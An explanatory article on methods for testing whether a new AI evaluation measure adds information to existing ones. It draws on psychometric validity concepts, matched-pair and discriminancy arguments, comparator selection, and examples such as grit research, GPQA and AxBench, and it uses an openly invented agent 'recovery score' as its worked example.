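# How to test whether a new AI evaluation measure adds anything to existing ones

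## Why a new measure may be an old one under another name

An AI evaluation measure is a procedure that turns an AI system's behaviour into a number. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. New measures appear all the time, and their authors tend to give them ambitious names, such as a score for reasoning, honesty or robustness. Researchers can test empirically whether such a score provides information that older scores did not. The methods for doing so have no single founding text and come from psychometrics (the branch of psychology that measures mental traits), from clinical statistics, where researchers ask whether a new blood test improves on what the doctor already knows, and from AI evaluation itself.

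A benchmark score is different from the property it is meant to measure. GSM8K is a well-known benchmark for language models, the AI systems that read and write text. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (grade-school word problems with short answers) and a metric (the share of answers that exactly match the correct one). Psychologists call the phenomenon a *construct*, meaning the property that a measure's designers want to capture. People can't observe mathematical reasoning directly, so they infer it from the percentage of correct answers. This inference can be wrong, because a model that met the same problems during training may score well without reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results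 as if score and capability were the same thing.

### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists use the term *jangle fallacy* for the mistake of assuming that two measures capture different constructs because their names differ. The opposite mistake, assuming that they capture the same construct because they share a name, is called the *jingle fallacy*.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) reprinted 1934 data that give an extreme example of jingle, where different things share a name. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test gave each child a second score for the same four traits. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The two scores correlated at .13 for courtesy, .12 for honesty, .10 for poise and .16 for school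 drive, so averaging the two courtesy scores would have combined two nearly unrelated quantities. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty, supposedly two different traits, correlated at .74.

"Reasoning" is an obvious place to look for the same problem in AI. It is the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and a set of physics questions and a set of logic puzzles can both be called reasoning benchmarks.

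Jangle matters more here because a new measure comes with a new name. The best-known recent case is grit. The psychologist Angela Duckworth introduced it as perseverance and commitment to long-term goals, and schools began training teachers to foster it. Psychologists had already studied conscientiousness, the disposition to be organized, productive and responsible, for decades. *Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 88 independent samples covering 66,807 people and found that the two correlate very strongly, at .84 according to *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here about 71%. Credé's explanation, in a 2016 Iowa State University press release, was that many questions on the two questionnaires are "almost word-for-word the same".

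The grit questionnaire has two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest, which relate to conscientiousness differently. In a meta-analysis, Credé and colleagues found that perseverance still explained some variance in academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness. Schmidt and colleagues then compared perseverance with productiveness, a narrower facet of conscientiousness, in a sample of 1,244 people and could hardly tell the two apart. Perseverance may well look new when compared with a broad conscientiousness score but redundant when compared with the right narrow one. Schmidt and colleagues also found that consistency of interest captured something the conscientiousness facets missed, but in the meta-analysis it added nothing to the prediction of academic performance.

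Some evidence does suggest that grit adds something to conscientiousness. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that grit was still associated with higher income and more overtime after the analysis removed what it shares with conscientiousness. The study measured conscientiousness with only three questions. The paper presents this as a hard test for grit because those questions lean towards industriousness, the part of conscientiousness closest to grit. That is fair, but three questions also leave much of conscientiousness unmeasured, and some of what grit appears to add could be the conscientiousness they missed.

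### Convergent, discriminant and incremental validity

In psychometrics, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. Three kinds of validity are relevant to whether a measure is new.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between measures of the same construct that use different methods. The courtesy scores of 1934 lacked it. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske combined the two requirements in a single procedure but did not present either as new. They said psychologists had been accepting and rejecting tests on such grounds for fifty years, and they quoted a 1954 remark by the American Psychological Association that a test's low correlation with athletic ability may matter as much as its high correlation with reading comprehension. They wrote that "Tests can be invalidated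 by too high correlations with other tests", because anyone who proposes a construct has in mind some difference between it and the constructs already in use, and that difference should be checked.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 by correlating its subtests with those of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Three of the social subtests measured memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of a person's mental state. If social intelligence is a separate ability, these should correlate strongly with one another, but their correlations were .30, .23 and .31. Sense of humour correlated more strongly with reading comprehension from the alertness test (.48), and recognition of mental states correlated more strongly with vocabulary from the same test (.47). They concluded that the data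 wholly failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

Two tests can also correlate highly because they share a method, such as a question format. Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. The peer ratings of courtesy and honesty probably correlated partly because children give high ratings on everything to classmates they like. Two multiple-choice benchmarks, one on law and one on medicine, could agree for a similar reason if some models are better at eliminating wrong options. The 1959 paper proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A measure does well if it correlates more with measures of the same trait that use a different method than with measures of different traits, including those that use the same method. *What AI Benchmarks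 Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

*Incremental validity* is the improvement in predicting some outcome that comes from adding a new measure to those already available. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit Lee Sechrest with first articulating the concept in 1963. Sechrest wanted a test for use in schools, clinics or hiring to improve not only on chance but also on simpler and cheaper tests, and on what the assessor would have anyway, which meant at least a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Hunsley and Meyer extend the requirement to any new scale added to an existing questionnaire, because without it people could recombine the same questions into new scores almost indefinitely.

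A measure's incremental validity depends on which existing measures it is compared with and which outcome it is used to predict. Hunsley and Meyer describe a comparison of two scales from a widely used personality inventory, both meant to pick up antisocial tendencies. The newer scale improved on the older one for most of the outcomes in the study, but the older one improved on the newer for several others.

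### What benchmark authors usually offer

Bean and colleagues examined how far AI benchmark papers meet such standards. They narrowed 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded the articles using a common list of questions.

| What the article contained | Share of the 445 |
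|---|---|
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

The top figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The 35.2% is more relevant, but comparing a new benchmark with similar ones only provides the data for a discriminant check. An author may report a correlation of .9 with an old benchmark as reassurance, when Campbell and Fiske would have taken it as a warning. The percentages are also rough, because coding the articles required judgement. On the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

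Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the same review and concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take a milder view, which I think is more workable. They treat validity as a property of a claim together with its evidence, so a benchmark that cannot support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one.

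A *criterion* is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a given textbook, while a *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning, can't be measured directly. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A correlation between the two scores would largely justify the claim that it can also answer the textbook questions. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs more evidence, because it goes much further beyond what was measured.

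Salaudeen and colleagues ask for nearly every kind of evidence to support a claim about a construct, such as reasoning. The tasks must cover the construct, and the results must hold outside the test setting. The scores must have the internal structure that the construct implies, agree with other measures of it, and not simply follow measures of something else. They should also predict any relevant real-world standard, and the consequences of relying on them matter too. The worked example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers have presented as a test of graduate-level reasoning. Working from the evidence in the original GPQA paper, Salaudeen and colleagues found that nobody had correlated its scores with other explicit tests of reasoning, and that it was unclear whether a high score reflected scientific reasoning or specialist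 knowledge and memorization. GPQA accuracy is still good evidence of how well a system answers questions of that kind.

### An invented example: the recovery score

Suppose someone proposes a *recovery score* for coding agents, which are AI systems that program in many steps, writing code, running it and reading the results. The score is the share of its own errors that an agent notices and repairs, so an agent that makes 40 errors and repairs 30 scores 0.75. The example and all its numbers are invented.

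The recovery score is the *candidate*, the new measure being tested. Its construct is roughly the ability to catch one's own mistakes. The *comparators*, the existing measures it must improve on, are task success (the share of jobs the agent completes correctly), cost per job, and a general capability index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

There is good reason to suspect jangle here, and a little algebra shows why. Say that an agent makes at most one error per job, that it errs on a share $e$ of jobs and repairs a share $r$ of those errors, and that a job fails only when an error goes unrepaired. Then task success is

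$$s = 1 - e(1 - r).$$

If every agent errs on 40% of jobs, this becomes $s = 0.6 + 0.4r$. Ranking agents by recovery then gives the same order as ranking them by success, so the recovery score adds no information beyond task success.

Agents with the same task success can have different recovery scores if their error rates differ. An agent that errs on 20% of jobs and repairs none of its errors succeeds on 80% of jobs, as does an agent that errs on 80% and repairs three quarters of its errors, but their recovery scores are 0 and 0.75. Cost might already distinguish them, however, because the second agent makes many repairs, which take extra steps. The recovery score may also overlap with the capability index. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together from one model to the next, along what researchers call a general capability factor, and stronger models may be better at repairing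 errors just as they are at most things.

Jingle, where different measures share a name, is also possible. One team might count an agent as recovering when it reruns a failed test and fixes the faulty line, and another only when it abandons a mistaken plan without a failed test to prompt it. Both teams would publish a "recovery score", and the two scores might agree no better than the courtesy scores did.

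Anyone proposing the recovery score therefore has to show that it is both distinct and useful. It is distinct if it separates agents that success, cost and the capability index together cannot separate. It is useful if knowing it improves a prediction somebody needs, such as how often a human programmer will have to fix the agent's code a month later.

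## What a matched pair can and cannot prove

The most direct way to show that the recovery score is distinct is to find two agents that score the same on the older measures but differ in how well they repair their errors. One such pair can refute the claim that the new score is redundant, but only under certain assumptions. Some worthless scores also pass the simplest version of this test.

### The redundancy claim

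Let $g(x)$ be the comparator's value for a system $x$, and $f(x)$ the candidate's value. The candidate is redundant if there is some function $h$ such that

$$f(x) = h(g(x)) \quad \text{for every system } x.$$

A candidate measure is redundant if you can work out a system's candidate score from its comparator score without running the new test. For example, error rate is redundant given accuracy because it is always 1 minus accuracy.

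A redundant candidate may have no linear correlation with the comparator, because the function $h$ can have any shape. For example, if systems' accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the candidate is the squared distance between accuracy and 0.5, the two scores correlate at 0 even though accuracy determines the candidate exactly. Conversely, a candidate that correlates with the comparator at .95 may not be redundant, since about 10% of the variance is unshared and systems with the same comparator score can still have different candidate scores.

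Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) says that properties A supervene on properties B if no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* puts it the other way around, saying that B determines A if sameness in B implies sameness in A. Candidate scores therefore supervene on comparator scores if two systems with equal comparator values always have equal candidate values.

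That version is easy to refute. If $g(a) = g(b)$, then $h(g(a)) = h(g(b))$ for any $h$, so redundancy implies $f(a) = f(b)$. Two systems with equal comparator values and different candidate values therefore rule out every possible $h$. The previous section's two agents both have 80% success but have recovery scores of 0 and 0.75, and no function can map 0.80 to both. Pairs that agree on both measures can't prove redundancy, because the next pair with equal comparator values might have different candidate values.

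Real systems almost never have exactly equal scores, so researchers set an *equivalence margin*, the largest comparator difference that still counts as a match, before they look at the results. A near match rules out less than an exact one. If two agents differ by 0.01 on success and by 0.75 on recovery, recovery could still be a function of success, but it would have to rise 75 times as fast. When every agent errs on 40% of jobs, recovery rises only 2.5 times as fast as success, so a factor of 75 is hard to believe. But very steep functions exist. For example, a certificate for agents with at least 80% success would separate an agent at 79.9% from one at 80.1%, yet it contains no information beyond success.

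### What the argument assumes

The two agents must have similar true scores on the existing measure, which equal observed scores don't guarantee. Two agents that each complete 40 of 50 jobs could easily have true success rates ten percentage points apart. Their difference on the candidate measure must also be more than noise, so that it would persist if someone reran the test.

The difference in scores must also come from the construct the measure is meant to capture. Suppose one agent logs every repair, the other repairs its errors silently, and the scorer counts log entries. Their recovery scores will differ even if they are equally good at catching mistakes. The pair still shows that the recovery score is not a function of success, but it provides no evidence that the score measures recovery.

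Finally, the comparator must be the strongest one available. A pair matched only on success shows only that the recovery score is not redundant with success. The two agents with 80% success may still differ in cost. To test the recovery score against success, cost and the capability index together, one can treat $g(x)$ as a list of the three numbers and look for agents that match on all of them. Alternatively, one can match agents on the best possible prediction of the recovery score from those three numbers.

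Adding more existing measures to the comparison eventually makes the test impossible to pass. If the comparison included a complete record of what an agent did, any score computed from that record would be redundant by definition. A candidate measure can therefore only be new relative to a particular set of existing measures.

### Two worthless scores that separate equal systems

Suppose we assign each model a permanent random number between 0 and 1 and publish it as a reasoning score. The score measures nothing, but any two models with equal accuracy will almost certainly have different scores. The difference isn't noise in the usual sense, because each model gets the same score every time.

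Researchers who study search engines often judge a metric by its *discriminative power*, the share of system pairs for which it gives a statistically significant difference. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, pointed out that a metric that ranked systems by name would be highly discriminative and perfectly consistent across search topics, but would not show which systems return better results.

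The other worthless score is accuracy with more decimal places. A leaderboard that rounds to whole percentages shows two models at 84.12% and 84.38% as tied at 84%. Someone could publish the unrounded figures under a new name, and the new score would separate many such ties. The extra digits may be reliable if the test is large enough, but they still measure only accuracy.

Counting how many different values a measure produces would therefore be a poor test of novelty. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses such a count for a different purpose, to compare methods of judging automatic translation metrics, because many ties make comparison difficult. On an English–German dataset with 31 metrics, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, produced 14 distinct values and a method called PPSR produced 31. The paper also counts how many of the 465 comparisons were statistically significant,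 which was 412 with PPSR and 196 with tau. This second count would penalize digits that are only noise, but not the unrounded accuracy from a very large test or a ranking by name.

### Independent evidence and reverse pairs

The random number violates the assumption that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the construct. To test that assumption, researchers need to find out which system has more of the construct without using the candidate measure. For the recovery score, they could plant the same bugs in both agents' code and count how many each agent fixes. They should record which agent fixed more before they see the recovery scores.

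With this requirement, the full definition of a *matched pair* is two systems that are equal on the comparator within a stated margin and that differ on the construct according to independent evidence. The candidate then has to rate the right system higher. Random scores would do so half the time, so a single matched pair is weak evidence that the candidate measures the construct, although it is enough to refute redundancy. Random scores would rank all five of five independent pairs correctly 1 time in 32, and all ten of ten pairs 1 time in 1,024. Pairs made from slight variants of the same two models are not independent and would count for much less.

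A second check is the *negative control*, an analysis in which the effect should be absent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes its use in policy studies, where researchers look for a law's "effect" in the period before the law existed. If they find one, something other than the law is probably responsible. For AI measures, researchers can run the candidate on systems that are equal on both the comparator and the construct. The simplest control is one model under two names. Unlike the random number, a sound measure won't separate the two copies.

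Neither check reliably detects a new measure that only adds decimals to an existing one. A model tested under two names gets the same unrounded accuracy, apart from noise. Independent evidence may also favour a model with 84.38% accuracy slightly more often than one with 84.12%, because almost any ability that rises with accuracy will tend to be a little higher in the more accurate model. Always using the existing measure at full precision would avoid this problem, but other duplicates, such as an existing benchmark with a finer marking scheme, may be harder to recognize than a rounded number.

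A *reverse pair*, meaning two systems that score the same on the candidate but differently on the comparator, shows that the candidate is not merely a finer version of the comparator. If it were, the candidate score would determine the comparator score, and no reverse pair could exist. For example, unrounded accuracy is a finer version of rounded accuracy, so two models with the same unrounded accuracy must have the same rounded accuracy.

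The difference on the comparator has to be large, because rounding can produce small ones. Models at 84.49% and 84.51% are almost equal on the unrounded score but appear as 84% and 85% on the leaderboard. For the recovery score, a convincing reverse pair would be two agents that both repair three quarters of their errors, where one errs on 80% of jobs and the other on 40%. Their success rates would be 80% and 90%.

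Reverse pairs don't replace independent evidence. Even the random numbers produce them when rounded to two decimals, because many models then share a number but differ widely in accuracy. A measure with no reverse pairs can still add information. Suppose a score is made by rounding success to a whole percentage and adding a thousandth of the recovery score. It would have no exact reverse pairs, because the success figure could always be worked out from it. But it would still contain real information about recovery, so it makes sense to separate the two parts and test the recovery part alone.

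### Consistency and discriminancy

*AUC*, a 2003 paper on classifiers by Ling, Huang and Zhang, formally defines how to compare two measures in both directions. A classifier sorts cases into positive and negative, and its accuracy is the share it sorts correctly. AUC is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 if it ranks by chance. In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers both sort 8 of 10 cases correctly but have AUCs of 0.96 and 0.64. In another, two classifiers have the same AUC but accuracies of 60% and 40%. Neither measure is therefore a function of the other.

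Two measures $f$ and $g$ are *strictly consistent* if they never rank two systems in opposite orders. Measure $f$ is *strictly more discriminating* than $g$ if it separates some systems that tie on $g$, while $g$ never separates systems that tie on $f$. Ling and colleagues illustrate this with student marks. Students with 91 and 93 get the same letter grade, but students with different letter grades can't have the same number. Number marks are thus consistent with letter grades and more discriminating.

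Most measures, including AUC and accuracy, don't meet such strict conditions, so the paper also defines degrees. Over all pairs of systems $a$ and $b$, define four sets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R &= \{(a,b): f(a)>f(b),\ g(a)>g(b)\}\\
S &= \{(a,b): f(a)>f(b),\ g(a)<g(b)\}\\
P &= \{(a,b): f(a)>f(b),\ g(a)=g(b)\}\\
Q &= \{(a,b): g(a)>g(b),\ f(a)=f(b)\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The degree of consistency $C$ and the degree of discriminancy $D$ are

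$$C = \frac{|R|}{|R|+|S|}, \qquad D = \frac{|P|}{|Q|}.$$

Let $f$ be the candidate measure and $g$ the comparator. $C$ is the share of pairs on which the two measures agree, among pairs that both of them separate. $P$ is the set of pairs that $f$ separates and $g$ ties, which show that $f$ is not redundant. $Q$ is the set that $g$ separates and $f$ ties, and $D = |P|/|Q|$. Ling and colleagues call $f$ a better measure than $g$ if $C > 0.5$ and $D > 1$. They compared every possible ranking of 16 cases, half positive and half negative, and found $C = 0.935$ and $D = 18.9$ with AUC as $f$ and accuracy as $g$.

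Four invented agents show how this works and where it goes wrong as a test of novelty.

| Agent | Task success | Recovery score | Success to four decimals | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.8013 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.7968 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.9021 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.6994 | 0.14 |

Four agents form six pairs. When we compare the recovery score with task success, A and B tie on success and differ on recovery, so they belong to $P$. B and C tie on recovery and differ on success, so they belong to $Q$. A succeeds more often than D but has a lower recovery score, so they belong to $S$. The other three pairs have the same order on both measures and belong to $R$. Counting pairs the same way for the other two columns gives the following results.

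| Candidate, compared with task success | $R$ | $S$ | $P$ | $Q$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery score | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Success to four decimals | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Random number | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | infinite |

Both worthless scores count as better than task success, but the recovery score doesn't, because its $D$ is exactly 1. The random number separates all six pairs, so $Q$ is always empty, $D$ is always infinite, and the Number counts as better whenever $C$ is above 0.5. That happens for exactly half of all possible orders, because reversing an order turns every agreement into a disagreement and vice versa, and $C$ can't be exactly 0.5 when five pairs differ on task success. With more agents, $C$ would usually be closer to 0.5, but it would still be above 0.5 about half the time.

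The criterion gives odd results here because Ling and colleagues designed it for choosing a finer replacement for accuracy. For a replacement, agreement with accuracy is good, and every reverse pair is a loss because accuracy makes a distinction that the replacement misses. When a candidate is supposed to measure a new construct, a $C$ close to 1 is a warning, much as a very high correlation was for Campbell and Fiske, and reverse pairs are evidence in its favour. $C$ and $D$ usefully describe how two measures relate, but the rule for which one is "better" doesn't apply here.

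People can also make a measure finer on purpose. *Rank Measures for Ordering* (Huang and Ling, 2005) modified AUC by weighting each positive case by its true position in the ranking. Over all possible orderings of eight items, the new measure had a consistency of 0.99 with AUC and a discriminancy of 13.67 over it. *Constructing New and Better Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Huang and Ling, 2007) gave a general method for building measures from existing ones and proved that the new measures are consistent with the originals and finer. It also found that algorithms trained with the finer measure usually made better predictions. Such measures can therefore be useful without capturing a different construct.

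The values of $C$ and $D$ depend on the systems compared. Nguyen and Kim (2021), in *Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020*, tested a score for artwork-labelling models that gives partial credit for near misses, such as "France" instead of "French". Compared with the ordinary score, it had a consistency of 0.92 and a discriminancy of 1.77. To get many models quickly, they took one neural network and varied its confidence threshold for assigning a label. They also counted approximately equal scores as ties, whereas the original definitions require exact equality. Different networks or another tolerance for ties could give quite different values.

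### When no pair turns up

A search for matched pairs can fail because the candidate and the comparator measure the same construct. It can also fail because two different constructs happen to coincide in all of today's systems, because the researchers looked at too narrow a range of systems, or because they had too little data. The failure alone doesn't show which reason applies.

Coston deals with a similar asymmetry in a test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than something it shouldn't predict, such as race or gender. In an admissions example, the test established that the algorithm predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but did not establish the same for race. The test may have missed a real difference, so this result does not prove that the algorithm predicts race as well as it predicts the intended outcome. Coston draws on the philosopher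 Deborah Mayo's idea that a claim gains credibility by passing a severe test, one that would probably have exposed any flaw. By that standard, a failed search for matched pairs supports the claim that a new measure is redundant only to the extent that the search was likely to find a pair if one existed.

When a search finds no matched pair, lack of data is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose 5% of all pairs of systems match on the comparator and a fifth of those differ on the construct, so 1% of all pairs qualify. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and if the pairs were independent, a search would find nothing about 64% of the time. With forty systems, which form 780 pairs, that chance falls below 0.1%. The real chances of failure are probably somewhat higher, because each system appears in many pairs. Imprecise scores can also cause a search to miss pairs. Researchers can check for this by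 planting a difference, for example by blocking half of an agent's repairs, and seeing whether their procedure detects it. If it misses a difference of the size they care about, they need more test jobs before they can conclude anything.

If the systems tested are too similar, the sample needs more varied ones. Ten versions of one agent may all make errors on about 40% of jobs, in which case recovery and success will rank them identically, as the formula in the previous section implies. The two measures could rank agents differently if the sample included agents from other developers with different error rates. If matched pairs appear in the wider sample, the original range was too narrow.

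If every existing agent erred on 40% of jobs, no sample of them, however large, would contain a matched pair, even though recovery and success would still be different things. A claim about today's agents therefore does not establish what a differently built agent would do. Weak supervenience in philosophy has a similar limit because it compares only things within the same possible world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix* to its supervenience entry explains.

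Researchers could investigate that possibility by trying to build a pair, changing how often an agent makes errors and how many it repairs while keeping its success rate fixed. If they succeed, the constructs are separable and only coincided before. If they try several quite different methods and every change in recovery brings the predicted change in success, the case for a single construct becomes much stronger. Only a proof would make it conclusive, such as showing that the candidate's formula uses only the comparator's value.

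A pair that researchers build on purpose shows that agents with equal success can differ in recovery, but not how often they do. An agent that makes errors on 80% of jobs and repairs most of them may exist only because someone wanted to test the recovery score. To estimate how often the score matters in practice, researchers have to take agents that people use and count how many pairs with equal success differ in recovery. If only 2 of 200 such pairs differ by a meaningful amount, someone choosing between equally successful agents will rarely learn much from the recovery score. They may still want it if an unrepaired error would have serious consequences, or if developers have a reason to raise their success rates in ways that leave recovery unchanged.

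## Choosing the strongest comparator and giving it a fair chance

If two AI systems score the same on a weak existing measure but differ on a new one, that is little evidence that the new measure adds anything. In the grit research, perseverance looked new until psychologists compared it with productiveness. The person who proposes a new measure usually picks the comparator too, and a famous benchmark is the obvious choice even if it has little in common with the new measure. The *strongest comparator* is the existing measure, or combination of existing measures, that best reproduces the new measure's results when researchers give it a fair chance.

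The strongest comparator may be something that nobody thinks of as a rival. Hallucination detectors, for example, try to flag false statements in a language model's answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors, since hallucinated answers tended to be longer. A new detector could therefore beat a well-known older one and still do no better than a word count.

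Weak comparators are an old problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Dacrema and colleagues blamed poorly chosen and badly tuned baselines for the "phantom progress" of neural recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. In the follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods outperformed 11 of the 12 neural systems whose results the researchers could reproduce.

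### Predicting the candidate from what people already know

To find the strongest comparator, researchers first list everything they can know about each system without running the new test. For the recovery score, the list would include task success, cost per job, scores on other coding benchmarks, the agent's release date, and easily collected counts such as steps per job or how often the agent reruns a test. It should also include the general capability index, which is often the hardest to beat.

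They then use the list to predict the candidate. Let $f(x)$ be the candidate's value for system $x$, $\bar f$ its average over all systems, and $\hat g(x)$ the value predicted by a formula fitted to other systems. The usual measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left(f(x)-\hat g(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x \left(f(x)-\bar f\right)^2}.$$

$R^2$ is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than guessing the average each time. It's important that $x$ is *held out*, meaning the formula was fitted without it, because with twenty items on the list and twenty agents, a linear formula can usually reproduce every recovery score exactly, even if the scores are random numbers. The predictor with the highest $R^2$ on held-out systems becomes the comparator.

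Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a test much like this on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. The data covered 96 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting, with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark in several ways, mostly from the other eleven benchmarks. Some predictors used factors, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture what the benchmarks have in common.

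| Predictor | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 |
| Average of the other benchmark scores | 0.771 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.800 |

Timing and scale alone account for almost half the variance. The three factors together are the strongest comparator, leaving about 19% unexplained, and some of that must be noise. The first factor comes from the same eleven benchmarks as the average, but using it alone as the comparator would have left 89% of the variance unexplained, and a researcher might have concluded that the economic benchmarks measured something almost entirely new.

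The result can also depend on the fitting method, so researchers should try several. Zhu tried four. The three factors beat the simple average with the two linear methods, which fitted best, but lost to it with the two methods based on decision trees. Researchers should choose the method, and make any similar choices, using only the training data, because choosing a method on the same held-out systems that supply the final figure makes that method look slightly too good. Zhu chose each method's settings and the factors this way, but picked the best method in each row by the reported errors.

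Near-copies can also inflate the result, because if one effort setting of a model is in the training data and another is held out, the formula is tested on nearly the same data it was fitted to. Zhu repeated the comparison with one row for each of 89 distinct models, and the three factors kept almost exactly the same advantage over the average.

A harder version of the test predicts new systems' scores using data from older ones. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the possible scores available, and built a tool called BenchPress to predict the missing ones. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 models, using five known scores per model and training only on data from before that model's release, with a median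 error of 4.83 points. They note that changing the testing software can shift a benchmark score by more than 5 points. If a new benchmark's results fall within a few points of such predictions, there is little evidence that it measures anything new.

A predictable benchmark can still be worth running. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that it may show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the test data. Those are good reasons to keep the benchmark, but they don't show that its overall score adds anything to existing scores.

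### Artificial blindness

Researchers can choose the right comparator and still test it unfairly. *Artificial blindness* occurs when a comparator misses a difference only because the test withheld information the comparator would normally have.

The simplest unfair comparison gives the comparator less information than the new measure. Suppose the comparator is a *judge*, a language model that grades an agent's work. The recovery score uses the full log of that work, but the judge receives only the finished code. If two agents submit identical code, one after many repairs and the other after none, the judge cannot tell them apart. The recovery score can, but this only shows that the log contains information that the finished code lacks.

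Researchers also lose information when they reduce a graded score to pass or fail. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 coding jobs, giving both 80% task success. On the other 20 jobs, one agent's code passes 90% of the tests and the other's passes 10%, so overall they pass 98% and 82% of all tests. If the benchmark already records the share of tests passed, matching the agents on task success treats them as equal when the existing data could distinguish them.

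Tests that are too easy have a similar effect, because both systems score near 100% however much they really differ. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Rescaling sometimes helps. BenchPress replaces a percentage score $s$ with $\log(s/(100-s))$, which makes the step from 98 to 99 about 18 times as large as the step from 50 to 51. Rescaling can't separate two systems that both score exactly 100, so researchers then need harder tasks.

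A comparator can also look weak because less work went into it. Researchers often spend months adjusting a new score, then compare it with an outdated version of a benchmark, or with a judge that uses a small, old model and an unrefined prompt. A fair test uses the comparator's current version and gives both measures the same examples for tuning and the same number of attempts.

To check for artificial blindness, researchers let the comparator read everything the candidate reads and see whether the gap closes. Let $A(f)$ be how accurately the candidate identifies the construct, judged by independent evidence. Let $A(g_0)$ be the comparator's accuracy as first tested and $A(g_1)$ its accuracy with full access. The share of the gap that closes is

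$$c = \frac{A(g_1)-A(g_0)}{A(f)-A(g_0)}.$$

If $c$ is close to 1, the candidate's advantage came from access to extra information and had little to do with the construct. A value near 0 is harder to interpret, because the candidate may capture something the comparator can't, or the comparator may have used the extra information poorly.

### AxBench and its critics

A dispute about *sparse autoencoders* illustrates both outcomes. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers hoped to use these features to detect concepts in text and to *steer* the model, which means changing its internal activity to make it write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the autoencoders with simpler methods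 on two sizes of the Gemma 2 language model, using sets of 500 concepts.

In the detection task, each method scored texts for the presence of a concept. The autoencoders had an average AUC of 0.695. A much simpler method reached 0.942 by subtracting the model's average internal activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. But the simpler method had 144 labelled example texts for each concept, while the autoencoder features came with only an automatically written description. When Wu and colleagues used the same labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders rose to 0.917. That gives

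$$c = \frac{0.917-0.695}{0.942-0.695} \approx 0.90,$$

so about 90% of the gap was due to the labelled examples. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, although Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical habits of the language model that wrote the test texts.

Using the labelled texts to choose features closed most of the gap in detection, but it didn't help with steering. A judge rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. The autoencoders scored 0.165 without the labelled texts and 0.157 with them.

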